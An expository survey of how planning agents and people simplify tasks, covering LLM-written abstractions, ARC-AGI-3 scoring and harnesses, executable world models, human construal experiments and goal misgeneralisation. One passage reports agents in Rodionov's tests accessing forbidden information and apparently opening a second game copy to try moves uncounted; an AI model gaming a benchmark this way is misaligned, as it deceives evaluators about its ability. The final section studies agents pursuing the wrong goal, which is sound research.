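- Whenever an abstract action leads from a matching state to a new abstract state, the real action is possible and leads to a state that matches the new one.
- In matching states, the abstract goal is met exactly when the real goal is.

Any solution to the abstract problem then translates into a solution to every real one. A sound model for planning may leave out some of the robot's options but must not include steps that the robot can't take. Soundness for a shield is the opposite, since its model must include everything that could happen.

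Cui and colleagues asked four language models to write the abstraction and the mapping for seven kinds of problem. A debugging program checked whether the abstract problem had a solution, whether that solution worked for each training example, whether its steps translated into real actions, and whether those actions reached the goal. The program reported any errors to the model, for up to ten rounds. The table gives the average share of new problems solved across all seven kinds.

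| Model | Without debugging | With debugging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen-3 Max | 0% | 7% |

With debugging, GPT-5.2 solved every new problem of three kinds, including carrying cars by ferry. No model solved any problem of two other kinds. In one, an agent walks along a one-way corridor to collect spanners. GPT-5.2 proposed the sensible abstract action "walk to spanner", but this can take several real steps, and the mapping allowed only one per abstract action. Its abstractions also often wrongly let the agent walk back. In the other, a hiker needs to know the distance to a goal, which the language for writing predicates could not express. The debugging program tests soundness only on its training examples, so an abstraction that passes may still fail on new problems.

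### Reusing "move to" in new games

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, by Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), tests whether an agent can save effort by keeping its abstractions from one game to the next. Their agent, TheoryCoder-2, uses GPT-4o to write operators, along with programs that check whether each predicate is true and a program that predicts the result of each move. A planner chooses a sequence of operators, and a search using the predicted results finds the moves that carry out each one. Other agents, such as WorldCoder, write a simulator of the game but no operators.

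TheoryCoder-2 wrote a "move to" operator in a game called Labyrinth, then reused it in Maze and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Ahmed and colleagues found that reuse reduced the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, by 7% in Maze and 15% in Sokoban compared with starting from scratch. Asking another language model, o4-mini, for the moves directly used even fewer tokens, and every method solved these games.

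Reuse reduced token use much more in BabyAI, a set of tasks with keys, doors and rooms. TheoryCoder-2 used about 42,000 tokens on two simple levels, where it learned to pick up objects and unlock doors. It then used only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each of three levels that combined these skills, compared with about 45,000 when it started from scratch. No agent solved the second of these levels, and only TheoryCoder-2 solved both of the others.

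In MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, TheoryCoder-2 learned "move to" in a small room and needed no further tokens for the next three levels. WorldCoder didn't either, so the saving there does not depend on having operators. But WorldCoder failed on the last level, where the agent has to kill an enemy with a wand, while TheoryCoder-2 solved it after learning a new operator for attacking.

TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens over all 13 tasks, compared with 268,000 when it started from scratch each time. o4-mini used 157,000 and WorldCoder used 438,000.

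GPT-4o wrote the operators after seeing only a game's starting position and an unrelated example, so it must have relied largely on what it had learned in training about things like keys and doors. Ahmed and colleagues expect less familiar environments to require trial and error. Their agent's predicates also depended on how they described the game. When they listed open and closed doors as two different kinds of object, the agent wrote faulty predicates, including some based on the assumption that a door disappears when it opens. It wrote correct ones after they described each door as a single object that could be closed or locked.

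## Language-model agents in games they have not seen

TheoryCoder-2 could write useful operators before its first move because it drew on GPT-4o's prior knowledge of how keys and doors work. Researchers need games with unfamiliar rules to find out how agents simplify a problem when they can't rely on such knowledge.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 games that the foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does, what the shapes are and how to win. Nothing changes between turns, so the player can think for as long as it likes.

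The designers used only basic ideas, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity and figures that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player can reuse any general rule it has learned, but has to start over if it has only found a winning sequence of moves.

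Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, and these are harder and share few rules with the public ones. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and uses the 55 fully private games for a competition.

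### A score based on actions

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how few actions they took, and uses someone near the middle (such as the third-best of five) as the baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, the level score is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Here is an example with six levels:

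| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 115% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | Unfinished | 0% | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | Unfinished | 0% | 6 |

The weighted scores add up to 646% and the weights add up to 21, so the agent scores about 31%. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which is 10/21 here, or about 48%. This limit prevents an agent from making up for missed hard levels by playing easy ones very fast.

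Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent is inefficient rather than unable to solve the games. Only actions in the game count, not reasoning, taking notes or running programs, so an agent can improve its score by replacing moves with computation.

### From under 1% to almost 100%

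At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.52%. Six months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9% on the semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

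That score depended on the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. A second harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With both set to the highest level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the second one. (The 99.9% came from a slightly lower effort setting.)

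OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one public game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. An agent that loses its reasoning after each move may have to work out the same rules repeatedly.

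ARC Prize released further results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a harness of the second kind. The games were presumably held out, because the foundation has said it will never put public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

Scores in the competition are lower because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model with 176 billion parameters and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tested ideas about the rules with short sequences of actions. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which it could still read after its conversation grew too long for the model to process at once.

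Agents reached 100% on the 25 public games by the summer. The foundation does not treat these scores as evidence of general ability, because a program that replays human moves also scores 100%. People who build harnesses can also study the public games and may do part of the simplifying themselves.

The foundation asked researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness transferred to some new games but not others.

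### How agents misunderstand a game

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize compared 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with strategies that people had written for the games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the three kinds of failure Kamradt found. A hypothetical game in which stepping on a red tile opens every red gate can illustrate them.

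- **A wrong general rule.** The agent sees the gate beside the tile open, and concludes that a tile opens the nearest gate.
- **The wrong familiar game.** The agent sees some loose blocks, decides that it is playing Sokoban and wastes its moves pushing them around.
- **A win without learning the rule.** The agent happens to step on the tile and reaches the exit, but never notices what the tile did. It knows no more about gates when it starts the next level.

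In all three cases, a simplification fails to transfer. The second agent uses a simplification from another game, and it does not fit this one. The other two use simplifications that were good enough for one level, like the single abstract state in the three-by-three grid, which worked until the goal moved.

### Text, programs and simplification

An agent might avoid such mistakes if it had to write its rules down precisely and test them. It can do this with an *executable world model*, a world model written as a program. The agent can try out a plan in the program without using any actions in the game, and it can check the program against the moves it has already made.

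Rodionov tested whether this helps by comparing four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Each version added something to the one before:

- **Text.** The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Program.** It must also maintain an executable world model and a planner, which it can organise as it likes.
- **Simplification.** It also receives regular prompts to simplify its model.
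- **Verification.** It also receives a fixed layout for its program and tools for checking it.

All four versions could write and run code, so the comparison between the first two tests only whether it helps to *require* a program. Every game started with an empty workspace, so these agents could transfer what they had learned from one level to the next but, unlike TheoryCoder-2, could not carry their notes and programs between games.

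The agent received simplification prompts whenever it stopped playing, usually at the end of a level. It got one light prompt early in the game and later got four in a row, three about the world model and one about the planner. Their instructions were to remove any distinction the evidence did not require, replace special cases with shared rules, and separate the layout of a level from the rules of the game. In the imaginary game, an agent with one rule for red gates and another for blue gates might replace both with "a tile opens every gate of its own colour". The new rule would also cover green gates if they appeared on the next level.

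The main checking tool replays every attempt so far:

1. It uses the agent's program to reconstruct the start of the attempt.
2. It compares the program's picture of the screen with the real one, cell by cell.
3. It feeds the recorded actions into the program, and after each one compares the predicted screen with the recorded screen.
4. It also checks whether the program correctly predicts that the game is continuing, won or lost.

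Another tool checks that the planner can solve the completed levels inside the model. The agent had instructions to run these tools after every change, but nothing forced it to. A program that passes the replay check fits what the agent has already seen, but may still be wrong about situations the agent has not met.

Rodionov ran each version once on all 25 public games, with two models and two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average RHAE.

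| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a program clearly helped in only one of the four settings and lowered the score in both GPT-5.5 settings. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game.

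Adding the simplification prompts raised the score by 3.39 to 8.38 points in three settings and lowered it by 2.94 points in the weakest setting. An agent that has not yet understood a game may damage a partly correct model by repeatedly rewriting it. But the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. In one game, the verification agent scored 100 with GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort but only 4.76 with the stronger GPT-5.5 at the same effort. A difference that large in one game changes the average over 25 games by 3.8 points, more than either the loss in the weakest setting or the gain in the strongest.

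Verification scored highest in every setting, though sometimes by only a small margin. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many resources as text alone. Since it combined a fixed program layout, ready-made tools and the replay check, we can't tell which of them helped.

The model and effort level often mattered more than which of the four versions was used. The average over the four versions rose from 34 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. For a given model and effort level, the best and worst versions were only 5 to 14 points apart.

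Rodionov later tested slightly updated text and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the verification agent finished all 183 public levels and the text agent missed five. At maximum effort, both finished every level:

| Agent at maximum effort | RHAE | Total actions | Resource use (millions of weighted tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 95.97 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verification | 98.77 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

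The human baselines total 17,135 actions, so even the text agent used 41% fewer. A strong enough model could therefore finish the public games efficiently without simplification prompts, a replay check or a requirement to write a program, though it may still have written some short programs.

Rodionov also had to stop agents from getting around the rules. In earlier tests, one agent clearly accessed information it was not supposed to have, and one apparently opened a second copy of the game to try moves without having them count. The new harness blocked web access and second copies, and hid the games' names. GPT-5.6 Sol could still have recognised the games by sight, since OpenAI released it after the games became public.

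### What goes into an executable model

Lehmann and colleagues leave the decision to build a model partly or wholly to the agent. In their Tycho system, an executable world model is a Python program whose four main functions set up a level's starting state, update the state after an action, draw the resulting screen, and check whether the level is won, lost or still going.

The program has to keep track of things that the screen does not show. If the screen shows only part of a map and scrolls as the player moves, two places can look identical even though moving right from them leads to different screens. A model that computed its state from the current screen alone would merge the two places, just as the abstraction in the five-state example merged 2a and 2b. Tycho's programs avoid this by starting from the first screen of the level and updating the state after each action.

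A program can also ignore much of what the screen does show. In a maze game called tu93, the agent reduced the screen's 4,096 cells to a map of 9 by 13 rooms. It kept track of the walls, hazards, goal, player and remaining moves, but did not predict exactly how the row displaying those moves would look. On the sixth level, the agent searched 189 states of this model and found a 13-action plan that removed a hazard and then reached the goal, and the plan worked in the real game.

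In tr87, a game about translating strings of symbols, the agent kept revising one program instead of writing a new one for each level. The fourth level introduced two-step translation, and the fifth let the player edit the translation rules. The sixth required both, which the program already covered, and the agent finished the level in 24 actions, compared with a human baseline of 146.

In ka59, an old rule failed on a new level. The game has pistons that can carry pieces past obstacles, and the agent's model assumed that every piston extends downwards. On the sixth level, the model had 6,888 reachable states, none of which was a win, which suggested that a rule was wrong. One of the pistons was attached to the floor, so the agent tried the rule that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to. The first action of the resulting plan also tested the new rule, because it revealed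 which way each piston pointed. The agent finished in 45 actions, compared with a baseline of 132.

The researchers picked these episodes because they were informative, so they show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

### When to build a model

In July 2026, Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies for building executable models. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 25 public games once with each policy. In two of the policies, a second language-model agent called the builder writes and repairs the program, but only the main agent plays the game. The accuracy column shows how often the program was right about every cell it predicted on the next screen.

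| Who builds the model | RHAE | Levels finished (of 183) | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| The agent, if it wants to | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| The builder, when the agent asks | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | About $6,510 |
| The builder, automatically after an error | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | About $9,020 |

Automatic repair gave by far the most accurate models, but a lower score than building on request. One possible reason is that the accuracy test is strict. A program that predicts every object correctly still fails whenever it gets one cell of a counter wrong, though it may be good enough for planning, as value equivalence would suggest. The automatic policy also had a working program before only 52% of its actions, and the accuracy figure excludes the rest.

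Automatic repair called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 for building on request. Seven of its games ended unfinished, and five of those had reached the limit on language-model calls, so it might have scored better with a higher limit.

The experiment does not establish which of these two policies is better. Their scores differed by 5.4 points, but when the researchers resampled the 25 games to see how much that difference depended on the particular mix, the 95% interval was −6.7 to 16.4. Building a model on request had a clearer advantage over having no model, at 9.4 points with an interval of 4.0 to 15.8. Neither interval accounts for random variation between runs.

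A model can also predict how a game behaves without identifying how to win. In sk48, a game with a gripper and blocks, the builder wrote a simulator that reproduced what the agent had seen. But the agent had never finished a level, so it had to guess the goal from pictures at the edge of the screen. It carried out plans for several possible goals and still had not finished a level after 314 actions. This happened under the policy with the highest overall score, while the automatic policy finished all eight levels of the same game.

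Lehmann and colleagues then ran the on-request policy with two newer models, and both scored 100. GPT-5.6 Sol took 7,766 actions and Claude Opus 5 took 6,641.

### After the scores reached the ceiling

In November, the same researchers repeated the comparison with four current models and three runs per policy. In the updated harness, the agent can commit to a series of actions that stops if the screen differs from a prediction. Every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.68, and the agents finished 1,196 of 1,200 games. The policies now differed mainly in cost and number of actions. The table gives the average for all 25 games.

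| Model | No model | Agent builds | Builder on request | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 ($26) | 6,623 ($35) | 6,531 ($91) | 6,516 ($164) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 ($49) | 6,763 ($62) | 6,449 ($161) | 6,277 ($335) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 ($142) | 8,092 ($146) | 8,247 ($134) | 7,050 ($460) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 ($164) | 7,234 ($158) | 7,177 ($160) | 6,791 ($449) |

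Automatic repair, which had looked wasteful in July, used the fewest actions with all four language models. With the GPT models, however, the differences among the three policies that build models were too small to rank them. The GPT models used about 5% fewer actions in a typical game when the builder was available, either on request or automatically. With Claude Fable 5.2, automatic repair used 12% to 14% fewer actions than each of the other policies.

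The Claude models benefited from automatic repair because they rarely built a model otherwise. In the 12 runs where they could choose, they called the builder once. They wrote some of their own search programs, but the first three policies were in effect the same for them. The GPT models used the builder regularly when they could.

These savings are expensive, since automatic repair cost between 2.7 and 6.8 times as much as playing without a model. That might be worthwhile for a robot that could break something with a wrong move, but not for a game in which moves carry no penalty. Overall costs have fallen sharply, though. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100 for $35 when it built its own models. Less than four months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had cost about $2,990.

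Plans from a faulty model often worked. Under automatic repair, between 31% and 45% of the plans that lasted to the end of a level led to a screen the model had not predicted. The builder repaired the model and the agent continued with the same series of actions, so the model's error had not changed which actions were best.

GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned something about the public games in training, because it solved them with very little exploration. The shortest known solutions to all 25 games take 5,499 actions in total, and with automatic repair the model took 6,277. That is just over four extra actions per level to find out the rules of games that come without instructions. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored almost 100% on the semi-private games.

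## Experiments on how people simplify, and comparisons with machines

The programs that game-playing agents write show which details of a game the agents kept. People rarely write down their simplifications, so psychologists have to infer them from what people notice, remember and do.

### Value-guided construal

A *construal* is the simplified version of a task that a person adopts for planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a construal by weighing how well its plan will work against the effort of keeping details in mind. They call this *value-guided construal*. In their example, someone pulls a coffee table across a living room without thinking about the couch. The plan seems fine until the person backs into the couch, so the theory judges each plan by its results in the real room:

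value of a construal = value of its plan in the full task − number of details it keeps

The construal has the same states, actions and rewards as the real task but leaves out some of the effects of actions, so it is a simplified world model rather than a state abstraction. In a maze, each effect that can be left out is one obstacle blocking movement.

Suppose the goal is six squares to the right of the start. Obstacle A blocks the straight route, and obstacle B is in a far corner. The route around A takes eight moves. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.99.

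| Obstacles kept | What happens in the real maze | Value of the plan | Cost of details | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stuck against A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | Reaches the goal in eight moves | −7.7 | 1 | −8.7 |
| B | Stuck against A | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| Both | Reaches the goal in eight moves | −7.7 | 2 | −9.7 |

The best construal keeps A and ignores B. The model allows for some randomness in people's choices, but with the researchers' settings this construal is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as the one that keeps both. Abel's compression method also trades size against lost value, but here a person makes a new trade-off for each maze.

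### What people noticed in mazes

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Each maze had seven obstacles shaped like Tetris pieces and the same cross-shaped wall in the middle. After each maze, the researchers highlighted one obstacle at a time and asked people how aware of it they had been, on an eight-point scale.

People were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would keep. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, awareness was 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The model also predicted awareness when the obstacles vanished after the first move, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

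However, in the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the route a person took predicted awareness even better. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best one, for example because they closed off a tempting alternative. They also replaced the awareness question with a memory test for half of the participants, who saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. Value-guided construal predicted these participants' recall much better than distance did.

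People might remember an obstacle because they looked at it or moved past it, even if they didn't use it in planning. To check this, the researchers showed other people the same mazes for the same length of time but asked them only to watch for a red dot. Another group followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for the memories of both groups.

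Attention also affects which details people keep. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025) reanalysed the maze data and added an eye-tracking experiment. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too, even after controlling for each obstacle's relevance. Value-guided construal doesn't predict this, because a useless obstacle takes the same effort to represent wherever it stands. The effect varied widely in strength from person to person, so the formula describes an ideal that people approach to different degrees.

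### Does a person have to solve the full task first?

A person would seem to need to know how a plan works in the full task before deciding which parts to ignore. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that searching for what to ignore in this way would take more effort than including everything. The theorems on merging states by their optimal action values have the same circularity, since computing those values requires solving the full task.

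Ho and colleagues calculated the model's predictions with a program that tried every subset of the obstacles, which meant 128 subsets for a maze with seven obstacles. They did not suggest that people do this, and they left open how people find good construals.

Chen and colleagues' answer is a "just in time" model, which adds a detail only when mental simulation runs into it:

1. The person starts with only the dot, the goal and the central wall in mind, and plans a route.
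2. The person imagines following the route one step at a time, and looks at the corresponding place in the real maze.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, the person adds it to the construal and plans a new route from there.
4. This continues until the imagined dot reaches the goal. Along the way, the person may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

In the two-obstacle maze, the person imagines walking straight ahead, meets A, adds it to the construal and plans a way round it. The new route doesn't meet B, so B is left out. The resulting construal is the same as the best one in the table, but finding it takes two rounds of planning instead of four.

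The researchers compared the two models on Ho and colleagues' data and on new experiments. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions for the obstacles and what people did.

| Experiment | What people did | Just in time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | Recalled obstacles in the four special mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1D | Uncovered hidden obstacles in the original 12 mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
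| 1E | Uncovered hidden obstacles in the four special mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2A | Recalled obstacles after predicting a ball's fall | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2B | The same, in scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

In Experiments 1D and 1E, people could see an obstacle only while they held the mouse over it. The just-in-time model did much better than the other model in these experiments, but the task also favoured it, because nobody could choose the best subset of obstacles without first uncovering them. In Experiment 1C, where people could see the whole maze while planning, the two models did almost equally well and made very similar predictions.

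Experiment 2B is a better test because people could see everything and the models made different predictions. Fifty people predicted which of five bins a ball would fall into after bouncing off obstacles, and then took a memory test. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles but would have landed in the same bin without them. Value-guided construal predicts that people will ignore these. The ball had only about an even chance of hitting other obstacles, but hitting them would change the bin, so value-guided construal predicts that people will remember them well. People had better memory for the obstacles the ball was certain to hit, as the just-in-time model predicts. The researchers had set both models' parameters in experiment 2A and did not adjust them for 2B.

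People in this test therefore kept details of the ball's path that made no difference to the answer. A value-equivalent model could leave them out. Keeping them might help if the boundaries between the bins moved, but the experiment did not test transfer.

Chen and colleagues also ran the models on 40 random mazes. The just-in-time model kept fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal, because it considers only those on the routes it happens to simulate. It gave the best balance of route length, computation and memory under most weightings of the three. Keeping every obstacle was better when computation was weighted heavily and memory lightly, because the just-in-time model has to plan again as it meets new obstacles.

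The method suits these tasks because only the dot or the ball moves, obstacles matter only at close range, and the person can always look at the scene again. In a familiar town, people may instead rely on landmarks they already know to be useful.

### Keeping an old construal too long

People often reuse a construal, which can cause trouble when the task changes. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho describes a classic demonstration from the 1940s, in which Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people fail because they think of the box only as a container, although they accept the solution as soon as they see it.

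Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) studied this kind of rigidity in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, with two online experiments on 377 and 294 adults. People navigated mazes with notched blocks. At first the notches were of little use, and people tended to treat each block as a solid obstacle. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people kept ignoring them.

The researchers explain this by the mental effort of representing details and of switching to a different kind of construal. Suppose a notch saves two moves per maze, keeping it in mind takes effort equivalent to one move per maze, and switching takes a one-time effort equivalent to three moves. Switching then loses the equivalent of two moves over a single maze but gains seven over ten mazes. Someone who considers only the current maze will therefore never switch. A computer model that included both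 kinds of effort explained people's good choices, mistakes and reaction times.

The just-in-time process would probably not correct this kind of mistake. It finds a missing obstacle when the imagined route runs into it, but a person who thinks of a block as solid never imagines a route through it and so has no reason to notice the notch. The learned shields had a similar problem, because banning an action kept the agent from collecting data that might have lifted the ban.

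### Working out what someone overlooked

If people act on simplified versions of a task, an observer can misread their behaviour. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not have noticed it. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard method for inferring people's goals from their actions, usually assumes that people know how the world works and choose nearly optimally, so it might infer that the driver wanted to drive on ice.

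Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse value-guided construal to infer what a person tends to overlook. They add a bias to the value of each construal, such as a tendency to ignore ice, and then estimate its strength:

1. For each subset of the objects in a scene, they calculate how a driver who noticed only those objects would drive.
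2. They calculate how likely each of these drivers would be to take the route they observed.
3. They calculate how likely a driver with a given bias would be to notice each subset.
4. They combine these probabilities and look for the bias that makes the observed routes most likely.

In a small grid world, a driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice had no direct penalty, but a car on it had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. In one scene with two patches of ice, the best policy avoided both. A simulated driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crossed the first patch, where a slip could only hit a cone, but avoided the second, which was beside parked cars. A simulated driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crossed both.

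Inverse reinforcement learning could not reproduce such behaviour in another scene, even though the researchers gave it the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two patches about equally often, whereas the best imitation mostly crossed only one and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

The new method recovered biases about ice and cones well across 1,000 simulated drivers. It was less accurate for parked cars, because hitting one has such bad consequences that even a driver biased against noticing them will usually take them into account. Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method on ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. It could use about 12 minutes of simulated driving per driver to estimate how the movements of other vehicles affected which one the driver noticed.

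The researchers estimated biases only for simulated drivers, which followed the model that the method assumes. Each driver chose a construal at the start and never changed it, whereas Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people add details as they plan. The method also requires knowing the driver's rewards. It is therefore not yet clear whether the method can distinguish a real person's oversight from an unusual preference.

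### People and language models in the same games

Researchers can also study construals by asking people to talk while they solve a problem. This *think-aloud* method became less popular because transcribing and coding speech takes a lot of work. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps for 640 people playing the Game of 24, a number puzzle. The automatic coding agreed moderately well with human coding.

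In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues applied the method to the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which players have to work out without instructions. They recorded 64 people and kept 144 successful runs. They also collected 250 published runs by language-model agents, 150 of which used special harnesses.

People often left out some of a rule's conditions, timings or distances when describing it. One player said that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't say how far behind it would be. Language-model agents were often more exact. One gave five row coordinates for a patrolling enemy's route and said the round trip took eight moves.

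Coarse descriptions appeared in 72 of the 144 human runs (50.0%) and in 17 of 119 successful model runs (14.3%). The model figure covers three harnesses (VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World), not all 250 model runs.

The difference might mean that people make do with simpler world models, but part of it probably comes from how each group recorded its thoughts. Schema and OPINE-World have agents write executable world models, which need exact numbers. A person talking during a game has little reason to mention that an enemy moves six pixels at a time, even after noticing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also played some of the games, helped label the records. The reported accuracy checks covered when players recognised a rule and why they acted, but not whether a description was coarse.

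People and models also explored differently. When people acted to gain information, 41% of their actions explored something unfamiliar without a definite hypothesis, compared with 11% for the models. Both tested a specific hypothesis about 49% of the time. Both also often compared what they saw to things they already knew. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then rejected the idea, and one agent compared a game to peg solitaire.

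### What verbal reports can show

Speech can reveal what a person's moves leave unclear. Someone who keeps pushing an object may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. In one game, the moves alone would not have shown that a player believed a shape had to enter another shape before it could change length. The player later discovered that clicking the shape's white end was enough and took back the earlier explanation.

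Researchers can conclude much less from what people do not mention. Liu and colleagues found only 15 cases in which a person accepted a false rule, compared with 593 in the 119 successful model runs. The models' notes and programs state rules explicitly, so mistakes are easy to find, while people may never voice a false belief. Sometimes a player's only sign of understanding was an exclamation, and the researchers had to infer the rest from later moves. The counts therefore don't show that the models were 40 times as prone to error.

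GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that an agent's public records can understate what it understood. With the standard harness, it finished 12 of the 25 games, and its public records contained evidence that it had recognised 78% of the main rules it could have observed. With the harness that preserves its private reasoning, it finished all 25, but its public records contained evidence that it had recognised only 41% of those rules. It presumably understood at least as much with the second harness but left less evidence in public.

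The comparison also includes only people who finished a game, and Liu and colleagues did not match the systems' budgets or how much of their reasoning was visible. They suggest building games too complex for anyone to model pixel by pixel. Players would then have to use coarse rules to succeed, and researchers could compare people and models by both how well they played and what they reported.

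## Experiments in which agents carry the wrong goal into a new setting

People who kept treating notched blocks as solid wasted a few moves but still reached the goal. An outdated simplification can do more harm when it concerns the goal, because the agent may then skillfully pursue the wrong one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent in a new setting earns little reward because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a failure in which the agent loses its competence and gets stuck or runs into enemies. A competent agent with the wrong goal can steer towards bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause by accident.

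Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. The agent then scores badly on that reward, whereas an agent given a wrong reward can misbehave and still score well on it.

Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all by comparing two explanations of its path: that it is seeking some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition never specifies how low the reward must be.

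### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

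An agent can also pick up a coin by accident, because the coin may lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage might come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would miss a coin it ignored completely. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this estimate, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

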